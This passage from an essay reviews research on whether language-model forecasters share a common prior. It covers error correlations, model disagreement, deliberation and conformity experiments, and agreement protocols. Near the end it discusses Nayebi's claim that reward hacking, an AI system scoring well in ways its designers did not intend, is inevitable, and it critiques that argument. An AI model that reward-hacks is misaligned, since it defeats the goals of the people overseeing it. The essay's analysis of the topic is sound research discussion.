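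The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two programs generate forecasts independently of the question and each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happen. Each forecast has a variance of 0.04 and the outcome has a variance of 0.25, so each error has a variance of 0.29. The errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 0.25 and their correlation is 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86, higher than any of Spiro's figures.

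The three models could still have at least as much in common as two random programs, because good forecasts follow the outcome and leave less of it in the error. This lowers the correlation to expect from unrelated mistakes. Spiro compares the 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no events and use the same definition of error.

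The correlation between the models' forecasts is a better measure because it doesn't use the outcomes. It can still be high because both models are good at telling which events will happen. Calculating it separately for events that happened and events that didn't removes that effect. A correlation also ignores any constant difference between two models, so it needs to be reported with the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between their forecasts.

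Three hypothetical pairs of models show how these measures can give different results. In each case, half the events happen. The *random* pair assign probabilities of 0.3 or 0.7 by coin toss. The *separate evidence* pair each assign 0.8 to 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't, and 0.2 to the rest. Their errors are independent. In the *shifted* pair, one model's probability is always 0.2 higher than the other's.

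| Pair | Correlation of errors | Correlation of forecasts | Correlation within each outcome | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Separate evidence** | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.19 |
| **Shifted** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The shifted pair have higher correlations than the separate evidence pair, although the shifted pair can't both be calibrated. The separate evidence pair are calibrated and could have a common prior. Even a high correlation within each outcome doesn't establish a common prior, since the forecasts of two models with different priors will rise and fall together if the models rely on the same polls.

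Spiro doesn't report the correlation of the forecasts or the gap between them, but the published figures are enough to calculate a typical gap. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The calculation uses the error correlations, each model's average error, and its *Brier score*, which is the average squared error. (A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.) The root-mean-square gap is 0.25 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.29 for each of the other two pairs. The average gap was smaller, because this measure gives extra weight to large gaps, but there was still considerable noise in this "single oracle".

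All three models were within 0.05 of the right answer on 27% of the questions. Spiro took this as a sign that the models had probably seen those outcomes in training. Without those questions, the gaps between the models rise to about 0.29 for the closest pair and 0.34 for the others.

All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Across five topics, their bias had a correlation of 0.87 with that of Metaculus's human forecasters before the release of ChatGPT. Spiro suggests that the models learned this bias from human writing. Five topics is a very small sample, but if Spiro is right, human writing would give separately trained models a common source for some of their starting assumptions.

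### Seven models and one World Cup

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models gave probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. Four were American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.3), two were Chinese (Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and one was French (Mistral Large 2512). Under matching conditions, the correlation between two models' forecasts averaged 0.943.

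Averaging the seven forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Because the Brier score uses squared errors, this improvement equals the models' average squared distance from their mean forecast, summed over the three results. Two models' probabilities for any one result therefore differed by a root-mean-square of about 0.06.

That is roughly a quarter of the gaps in Spiro's data. The World Cup models are newer, and none of them could have seen the results in training. But football may also be an easy subject to agree on. When a strong team plays a weak one, any informed forecaster will favour the strong team, and this alone produces a high correlation across matches. Bookmakers also publish odds, and the models' stated reasons mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often when they had web access. Some of the agreement may therefore come from models reading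 the same odds.

Models from the same developer don't always agree. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models ranked 30 ventures by how much money they expected each to raise. Rankings from different versions of GPT-5 had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with each other, but those from Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash differed sharply.

### When hedging looks like agreement

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to four Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models, with no other information. They then correlated the models' squared errors:

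| Pairs | Events resolved by the end of 2024 | Events resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Claude models** | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| **Two Qwen models** | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **One of each** | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The Claude models could have learned the earlier outcomes in training. The Qwen models' training data stops in October 2023, before both groups of events, and the correlation between the two Qwen models barely changed from one group to the other. This fits the idea that models differ more when some of them may have learned the outcomes in training. However, the training data of one Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, runs to January 2026, so it may include some of the later outcomes too.

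The rise to 0.75 is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it looks. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two models each assign every event a probability of 0.2 or 0.4 at random. Both have small squared errors when an event doesn't happen and large ones when it does, so their squared errors have a correlation of 0.80 even though their forecasts are unrelated. The later Polymarket questions were similarly unbalanced, with one answer right about 68% of the time. Li and colleagues think a shared tendency to hedge towards the base rate explains the result. The Claude models' Brier scores were only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

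### Seven readings of the same transcript

Forecasters may differ because they know different things. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, largely removed that explanation by asking seven models from different companies to rate the same question-and-answer sessions, taken from 1,946 earnings calls that large US firms held in 2024. The models rated each session on thirteen measures, including sentiment and political risk, using the same definitions and scales. The ratings aren't probabilities, but they show how much models can differ when they rate the same text.

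The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. Differences between transcripts that the models agreed on accounted for 34% of the variation in scores. Another 33% came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, and the remaining 32% came from differences in how individual models scored particular transcripts, including random noise. Anyone who knows that a model always scores high can correct for that, but its deviations on individual transcripts are much harder to predict.

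Some of the disagreement came from miscounting. One measure was the number of specific terms, such as names and dates, divided by the total number of words. It had the lowest correlation, 0.23, partly because the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double. Using the true word counts raised the correlation to 0.47. When Boustanifar and Mansouri retested 250 calls with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026, the correlation between the two companies' models on this measure rose from 0.37 to 0.61. The correlation for the clarity of management's answers rose only from 0.68 to 0.73.

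### Teams of one model and teams of two

If different models bring different knowledge to a question, their disagreements should be more informative about the answer than disagreements among copies of one model. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared two teams of five agents that answered questions independently. In one team, every agent used Qwen3.5-27B but had a different role, such as devil's advocate. In the other, two of the five agents used Llama-3.1-8B instead.

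The mixed team disagreed less often than the copies. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, it failed to reach a unanimous answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the copies. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 49.2% and 54.3%. But the size of the mixed team's majority was a better guide to whether the majority was right. A common measure of this is the chance that a correct majority is larger than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. On StrategyQA it was 0.675 for the mixed team and 0.647 for the copies, and on TruthfulQA it was 0.881 and 0.798.

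The copies had the same weights and the same question, so their disagreements came from their roles and from random sampling. Neither source gave them any facts about the answer, which would explain why their disagreements were less informative. However, the evidence comes from only one pairing of a stronger model with a weaker one. A more elaborate predictor that also used the agents' arguments did better with the mixed team on TruthfulQA but slightly worse on StrategyQA. Jiang suggests that Llama, the weaker model, sided with the majority more often. Llama may also have argued less forcefully as devil's advocate, if it had that role.

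### Where a gap comes from

Suppose two models have the same documents in their prompts, and one gives an election result a probability of 0.62 while the other gives it 0.55. Several things other than a difference in their priors could produce the gap.

Some of the gap between two models' forecasts can be run-to-run noise. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B twice on 500 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting. Although each forecast was the median of five samples, the two runs differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, it gives the difference between two equally noisy models a standard deviation of about 0.075, so a gap of 0.07 between single runs could easily be noise. Averaging 25 runs of each model would reduce the standard deviation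 to 0.015, and the same gap would then be hard to dismiss as noise. Larger models can be much steadier. Andrews and Sarkar's main model repeated 95% of its answers exactly.

In the World Cup study, asking for a predicted score before or after the probabilities barely changed the Brier score and moved the average probability of a draw by only 0.2 percentage points. Qwen's average forecast changed more, falling from 0.49 to 0.39, when Lu and Zhang told it to pay more attention to base rates and gave it fewer, more relevant articles. Their design doesn't show how much of that drop came from the instruction.

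A model with a later training cut-off may have the outcome in its training data, and even if the event is still in the future, that data covers more of the run-up. Cut-offs matter less when the prompt contains everything relevant. Across the 21 pairs of models in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the gap between two models' cut-off dates was unrelated to how well they agreed about the transcripts.

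**Retrieved evidence.** Giving Qwen news articles raised its average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49, although only 15% of the events happened. News can also change models' accuracy in different directions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 25 questions in each of six subjects, with and without news. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Giving two models web access doesn't give them the same evidence. In the World Cup study, one model searched in only 48% of the forecasts where it could, while others searched every time.

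Karkar and Chopra asked for a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1, and scored the confidence as the probability of yes. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 questions on geopolitics correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of yes that matched its answers, its score could not have exceeded 0.34, because each correct answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1. GPT-4.1 probably sometimes gave its confidence in the answer "no", so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a bad mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 each answered 21 questions correctly, with Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.14. Much of the apparent difference between these models may therefore come from how they interpreted the instructions.

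Any gap that remains after these checks is a stable difference between the models. It could still come from what each model learned in training, so it isn't necessarily a difference in priors. The World Cup study controlled for several of these causes by giving every model the same matches and prompts, and by turning off web access in half the runs. But it ran each model only once per condition, and its typical gap of 0.06 between models is about the same size as the gap Lu and Zhang found between two runs of one small model.

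### One prior, two readings

Models can also differ because they understand a question differently. In one of Karkar and Chopra's examples, a model had to predict whether "MATS applications" would open in March. It took MATS to be an academic programme and said yes, but when given news it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and said no. Boustanifar and Mansouri report a similar case, from a call in which the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75, citing the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen model also mentioned the tariffs but scored the call 0.00, because it didn't count them as political risk.

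Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, show that Aumann's theorem fails in such cases even with a common prior. Their simplest example has a single state of the world, so both agents must give it probability 1. One agent reads a sentence as true in that state and the other reads it as false. If both know about the two readings, it is common knowledge that one is certain the sentence is true and the other is certain it is false. If neither has thought of the other's reading, each believes that everyone shares their view.

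In the election example, "wins" could mean getting the most votes or taking office. Suppose both models give probability 0.55 to the candidate doing both, 0.07 to the candidate getting the most votes without taking office, and 0 to the candidate taking office without getting the most votes. A model that interprets "wins" as getting the most votes will forecast 0.62, and one that interprets it as taking office will forecast 0.55, even though they assign the same probability to every possible result.

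Halpern and Kets also prove a limit on this kind of disagreement. If agents have a common prior and their probabilities for a sentence are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by at most ε, the total prior probability of the states in which the agents' readings of the sentence conflict. Here ε is 0.07, so a gap of 0.07 is possible but 0.20 is not.

Two agents can interpret the same document differently, just as they can interpret the same question differently. They then condition on different events, so their posteriors can differ even about a question they both understand in the same way. Putting identical documents in two models' contexts therefore doesn't guarantee that they have the same information.

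An outside observer can always redescribe agents who share a prior but interpret statements differently as agents who interpret them the same way but have different priors. Halpern and Kets use an example with three agents to show that the reverse isn't always possible. The first agent knows whether a claim is true. The others have no private information and give the claim probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. Both are certain that the claim is true exactly when the first agent believes it. If the three had a common prior, the event that the first agent believes the claim would need a prior probability of both 2/3 and 3/4, so different interpretations can't explain the gap.

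An experimenter could run a similar check on two models by asking each for the probability that the electoral commission will declare the candidate elected. If the models then give the same number, they had probably interpreted "wins" differently. If they still give 0.62 and 0.55, and both are certain that the candidate wins exactly when the commission declares it, different interpretations of "wins" are not the cause of the disagreement.

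## What happens when models see each other's forecasts

In most of the comparisons so far, each model answered alone. We can also learn why models disagree by letting them read each other's forecasts and answer again, because the possible explanations imply different results.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Gap between forecasts after exchange | Accuracy of the group |
|---|---|---|
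| **Common prior, same evidence** | No gap to begin with except noise, so nothing to exchange | Unchanged |
| **Common prior, split evidence** | Closes | Improves |
| **Different priors** | May remain | Improves only if someone had new evidence |
| **Conformity** | Closes | No better |

*Conformity* here means moving further towards other agents' answers than the evidence in those answers justifies. The agreement theorem gives the prediction for split evidence, but agents can also agree before they have pooled all their evidence, as in the example with two fair coins. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) cites work on which priors rule out such early agreement. The models that started from different priors, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(20, 80), and read about the same 100 patients could exchange honest forecasts indefinitely and still stay at 0.598 and 0.400.

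Averaging forecasts can reduce error without adding any information about the event. For example, if three models give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it happens, their average squared error is 0.22. If all three move to their average of 0.6, the error drops to 0.16. So a fair test of whether the exchange improves accuracy compares the group's forecast afterward with the average or median of its members' earlier forecasts.

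Pooling evidence can move a forecast outside the range of the agents' individual forecasts, which averaging can't do. If two agents share a prior of 0.5 and each reaches 0.8 from independent evidence, both should end at 0.94 after pooling that evidence.

### Different models with the same facts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each group was either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together or three copies of one of these models. Each question came with three short summaries of background information, and the models in a group received either all three or one each. They first forecast alone, then read each other's forecasts and reasons and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm told them in the prompt that they did not have to change their minds.

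The score was the *log loss* of the group's median forecast, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.693.

| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different models, same summaries** | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| **Different models, split summaries** | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
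| **Copies, same summaries** | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| **Copies, split summaries** | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the improvement for different models with the same summaries is statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual stricter threshold for four tests (0.0125). If it is real, it counts against the view that these models had a common prior and the same evidence. Their prompts contained the same facts, so the improvement didn't come from differences in the prompts. One model may have learned something relevant in training or noticed an argument that the others missed. Such an argument can help a language model, but not Aumann's agents, who already see everything that follows from their information.

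Copies with the same summaries did not improve, as expected, since they had nothing to exchange. Copies with split summaries should have improved if they had a common prior and pooled what they knew. But before any exchange, models with one or all three summaries were not significantly more accurate than models with none, so sharing the summaries could not be expected to help. The test was also imprecise. The 95% interval for copies with split summaries runs from an improvement of about 0.035 to a deterioration of about 0.051, so it includes a benefit as large as the one for different models.

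Schneider and Schramm don't report how far apart the models' forecasts were after the exchange, so their results can't show whether a gap remained.

### Groups told to reach a consensus

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room. The models first answered alone, then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. In one study they estimated from 14 photographs how many plastic discs were in a jar. In another they rated 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, half accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. They also forecast 44 results from the 2026 World Cup.

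In all three studies, a group's consensus was more accurate on average than the mean of its members' first answers. For the discs, the squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Showing the models each other's numbers without a conversation also helped, but less. The researchers also tested groups made up of copies of a single model on the discs and the papers, and conversation did not improve accuracy for any of the three models.

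Nearly every group converged (167 of 168 on the discs, all 600 on the papers and 175 of 176 on the football). But the prompt told the agents to try to reach consensus, and the conversation ended once they all gave the same answer. An agent could therefore agree to a number just to finish, so the convergence is not evidence of the kind of updating Aumann described. The private answers the agents gave afterwards are more informative, because the prompt allowed any value. For the papers, these mostly repeated the agreed rating. For the discs, they were on average slightly more accurate than the consensus.

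The gain in accuracy is harder to dismiss because averaging alone can't produce it, but the models could achieve it without combining different pieces of evidence. In each of the three studies, one model's independent answers were more accurate than the consensus of the mixed groups. That model was Gemini for the discs and the football, and Claude for the papers. Suppose the best model overestimates a number by 10 and the other two by 30. The average of all three is about 23 too high. If the conversation moves the group towards the best model and it settles on an overestimate of 18, the consensus is more accurate than the average but less accurate than the best model alone. Copies of one model can't gain this way, because none is systematically better than the others. Giving more weight to whichever agent argues best may be sensible, but agents with different priors could do it too.

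### Copies with different evidence

Giving different documents to copies of one model is the best available test of a common prior with split evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran such a test on 375 Polymarket questions, each with up to 30 documents. Their system, InfoDelphi, gives half the documents to all three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and divides the rest among them. Each copy makes a forecast, reads the others' probabilities and reasoning, and then makes a new forecast. The system then combines the three forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

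The Brier score of the combined forecast improved from 0.206 before the exchange to 0.178 after it. When the copies saw only each other's probabilities and yes-or-no predictions, without reasons, the score was 0.211. When all three copies read every document, it was 0.193. In a repeat of the main experiment, the score averaged 0.208 before the exchange and 0.189 after it over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009 for the later figure. So the benefit of exchange seems real, but the difference between split and shared documents could be noise.

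This is the result that best fits a common prior with split evidence, but some of the documents revealed the answer. One question asked whether buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to a sale of digital tokens. The first copy gave this a probability of 0.86. The second had a page showing that Polymarket had already settled the question as "no". After the exchange, all three copies were at 0.11 or below. The copies did pass information to each other, but repeating a known answer is much easier than combining partial evidence.

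Agents can gain information about an outcome by exchanging only numbers, as Ann and Bob did, so Li and colleagues' argument that they can't doesn't hold in general. But Ann could work out what Bob's number meant because she knew everything he might have heard. A copy that sees "0.12" from another copy can't determine which documents produced it. Poor calibration makes the number even harder to interpret. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that models' uncorrected probabilities were often no more useful to a partner than a choice of action alone.

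Copies can also count shared evidence twice. Another question asked whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November. All three copies had reports of the same strikes in June, and each first gave a probability of 0.98. After they read each other's reasons, their forecasts rose to 0.995 or higher, but the answer was no.

Groups did worse in other experiments with split evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which a group can find the right option only by combining facts that different members hold. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups built from 15 models often had enough information between them but still converged on a wrong answer, and larger models were not reliably better. In these cases, the agents came to agree without the pooling of information that a common prior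 should make possible. They may still have had a common prior, because they could have failed to mention the facts that mattered or to see what followed from them.

### How much of the convergence is conformity?

When several copies of a model answer the same question, most of the benefit comes from taking a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested groups of five copies on seven sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy alone, 76.9% with a majority vote on the copies' first answers, and at best 73.8% after a debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

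Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent treats a peer's answer as a new observation. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to having seen six observations in favour of the right answer and four against, so it gives that answer a probability of 0.6. A copy with the same belief will choose the right answer with probability 0.6. Hearing the copy's answer moves the agent's probability to 7/11 if the copy is right and 6/11 if it is wrong, so the expected probability is still 0.6. Debate therefore changes beliefs without improving them on average. If the agents are copies with identical information, the updating in this model amounts to conformity. Agents who knew they were such copies would not update at all, because another copy's answer would give them no new information.

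To measure conformity directly, an experiment has to separate the effect of seeing peers' answers from the effect of answering again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. Each copy then answered the questions on which they disagreed again under three conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing their answers alone, and seeing their answers with their reasoning. Copies that saw nothing from their peers still changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept in that condition, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw the peers' answers alone. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

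On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when the copies thought again alone, and to 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. But a majority vote over all the questions scored 77.35% in both cases. This fits conformity well. Many copies moved to better answers, but mostly on questions where the group would have voted for the right answer anyway or where other copies moved to worse ones. Instability varies greatly between models. With no peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

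Moving towards others' answers is sometimes reasonable. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often 12 models conformed to a group's answer. The six that could reliably solve the tasks alone conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. A rational agent would also rely more on others when it is unsure, so this pattern could reflect either conformity or good updating.

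An experiment can distinguish them if it specifies how accurate the peer is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from another model whose accuracy was stated. Suppose a model is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 56%. After opposing advice, the main model in the study, Gemma 3 12B, moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take its confidence down to about 27%. After supporting advice, it moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

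The same model could also stick too closely to its own first answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid the first answer but only 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it, even though a model's own earlier answer is not new evidence about a city's latitude. So if two models still disagree after seeing each other's forecasts, this effect may be the reason, and any convergence may come from too much deference.

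### Gaps that remain after several rounds

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far five models shifted when a peer's opinion changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, a ten-point change in the peer's opinion moved Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 4.3, with the other three in between. In a check on two of the models, an anonymous number had about the same effect as a peer's opinion. Yang takes this to mean the models were responding to evidence, but it could also be anchoring, the tendency to drift towards any recently seen number.

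Yang then gave groups of six copies of the same model different starting opinions and had them discuss in ordinary language. The spread after discussion was 3 to 5 points for Claude and GPT-5.5, and 59 to 76 points for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. DeepSeek had been the most responsive to a single number, yet its copies stayed far apart in a group. Since all six agents in a group had the same weights, even a large gap after discussion doesn't show that agents are different models or had different training. They may just be defending the opinion the prompt gave them.

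Random starting opinions are useful for detecting conformity because they contain no information. In one test, groups discussed what percentage of the Earth is covered by water, which is about 71%. Copies of Qwen ended near 71 whether they started low or high. Copies of DeepSeek and Gemini ended near their starting average, whatever it was. This is consistent with conformity, since arbitrary opinions overrode an answer the models could have given alone. On debatable questions, such as remote work, all four models in the test averaged their starting opinions.

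Discussion can sometimes move a group's forecasts outside their starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model discuss a medical diagnosis for five rounds, all with the same list of symptoms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the right disease often rose above the highest starting value. The researchers explain this as a steady pull on each copy towards its own hidden belief. Adding that pull accounted for 44% of the variation in how Llama's forecasts changed in new runs, compared with about 5% for averaging. It gave no improvement on average for Qwen3-32B and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

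These copies all had the same evidence, so pooling it can't explain why their revised forecasts fell outside the range of their original ones. They may have reasoned better on a second attempt. In an example from Li and colleagues, three copies gave probabilities above 0.9 to the release of Gemini 3.0 "on November 28", although they knew that it had come out on November 18. They had read the question as asking about a deadline. After seeing each other's reasons, all three lowered their probabilities to 0.03.

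Passing opinions as text can also distort them. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four models each changed the strength of a belief differently when it passed through written messages, and that groups that yielded easily could reach a confident but wrong consensus because of these distortions.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

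A better experiment would compare models' forecasts after an exchange with their forecasts after reading all the evidence themselves. Suppose two models each read half of the documents and assign an election result probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50. In fresh contexts with all the documents, they assign it 0.62 and 0.55. If the models in the original contexts then exchange information and end near 0.62 and 0.55, they have shared their evidence well, and their remaining disagreement has another source. If they stay near 0.70 and 0.50, they haven't communicated much. If both end at 0.60, the exchange has removed a disagreement that would have remained had they both read all the documents.

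The next step would be to let the models exchange forecasts and reasons after both have read everything. If the gap between 0.62 and 0.55 persists over many rounds, that favours different priors, provided that copies of one model close such gaps under the same conditions. If the gap closes and the forecasts become more accurate than the average of their earlier forecasts, the models probably shared useful knowledge from training or better arguments. If it closes with no gain in accuracy, conformity is the more likely explanation.

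One experiment would need to combine several controls from the existing studies. Some models should reconsider their forecasts without seeing any from peers, as in Hao and colleagues' design. The prompt should not ask for consensus, and the final forecasts should be private. The researchers should check beforehand that the documents make a model more accurate when it reads them alone. They could also show some models a number and tell them that a computer drew it at random, because only conformity or anchoring would make the models move towards it.

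Such an experiment would need about 1,900 questions to reliably detect an improvement of 0.02 in log loss, because forecasts from copies with split summaries varied so much in Schneider and Schramm's study. That is more than nine times as many questions as they had.

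## Reaching agreement without a common prior

Agents with a common prior eventually agree if they keep exchanging posteriors, but the original proof's limit on how long this takes grows with the number of possible states. Aaronson found a limit that doesn't depend on the number of states. Later researchers have tried to prove his result without assuming a common prior. The most practical attempts replace the prior with a record of how earlier forecasts turned out.

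### How long agreement takes

Aaronson requires only approximate agreement. Two agents *(ε, δ)-agree* when their probabilities differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. He proves that agents who take turns announcing their posteriors will (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. To come within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.9, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages. To come within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64.

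The expected squared error of the announcements explains the limit. In the ticket example, Ann starts by saying 1/2, which has an expected squared error of 1/4. Bob's reply of 1/3 or 1 lowers this to 1/6, and Ann's next number lowers it to 1/8, where it stays. At each step, the error falls by the average squared gap between the new number and the one before. Bob's reply differs from Ann's 1/2 by 1/6 for three of the tickets and by 1/2 for the other, so the average squared gap is 1/12, which equals 1/4 − 1/6.

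If the new number differs from the last by more than ε with probability at least δ, the error therefore falls by more than δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so such a change can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, so it is the same whether each agent has ten bits of private information or 10,000, although exact agreement could require them to exchange every bit.

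The messages can also be short. Aaronson gets a limit of the same order when each agent says only whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private information.

The common prior is a strong assumption. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Bob thinks there is a 5% chance. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to average 90% once he has heard hers. People seldom go into an argument expecting that. The guarantee of agreement also depends on how good the prior is, since the true state may be one that both agents thought extremely unlikely. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

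### Different priors and many agents

Agents can agree even if their starting distributions don't overlap. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example with four states, a to d. Alice is initially certain that the state is a or b, and Bob is certain that it is c or d. Each splits the probability evenly within their pair, and would split it evenly within the other pair if they turned out to be wrong. When the state is a or b, both give a probability of 1/2 to a, and this is common knowledge. By the paper's definition they have no common prior, because their starting distributions differ. However, a single distribution that is split evenly between a and b would reproduce both of these posteriors.

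*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) asks how long people and capable AI agents would need to coordinate when they may not have a common prior. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), considers N agents and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective, such as harmlessness, that scores every state from 0 to 1. Each agent calculates its expected score for each task from its own prior. The agents reach *⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement* when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

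Nayebi uses Hellman's prior distance, written ν, to measure how far apart two agents start, but doesn't halve the total. The two agents whose distance was 3/35 on Hellman's scale are therefore 6/35 apart on Nayebi's.

In Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange expectations until they have learned enough to have a common prior, and then follow a version of Aaronson's protocol. The number of messages grows at most in proportion to

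MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The term with D covers finding a common prior, so the number of states matters again. The other term covers reaching agreement once the agents have a common prior, and it grows by a factor of 128 when the number of agents goes from two to four. Neither term includes the prior distance.

This upper bound can't hold for every group of agents. Its proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some message will soon rule out states that one of them considered possible. That is true of agents with a common prior. But the two models that started from Beta(1, 1) and Beta(20, 80) and read about the same patients have no private information. Each can predict what the other will say, so no message rules anything out and they never agree. The procedure can work only if sharing the agents' private information is enough to make their posteriors agree.

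Nayebi's lower bounds don't rely on that step. They give the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case, up to a constant factor:

| Protocols covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| **All protocols** | MN² log(1/ε) |
| **Those that leave posteriors less than half the prior distance apart** | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| **Those in which agents first build a common prior and no single bit changes their beliefs very much** | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

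Nayebi concludes from these results that encoding all human values in AI systems is "inherently intractable", and that developers should look for a short list of objectives on which people can agree. The advice is sensible, but the theorem gives it only limited support. The work of reaching agreement grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so twenty objectives take twice as much work as ten. It becomes unmanageable only if the list of human values is enormous, and the theorem doesn't establish how long that list is.

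In Nayebi's model, agents with limited computing power learn one another's priors by sampling, and for some pairs of priors a distance ν apart, they need at least about 1/ν samples. If the priors differ only over a one-in-a-million event, the agents need roughly a million samples. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well in ways its designers didn't want, is "globally inevitable" when there are very many states, and recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety. The bound shows that sampling everything evenly will miss rare disagreements, but reward hacking also requires the AI system to find and exploit those disagreements, which the bound doesn't address.

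### Calibration in place of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition that can be checked against outcomes. In its example, a doctor and a model make predictions about one patient after another. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as a patient's reaction to touch. For each patient, they take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and then both learn the patient's outcome.

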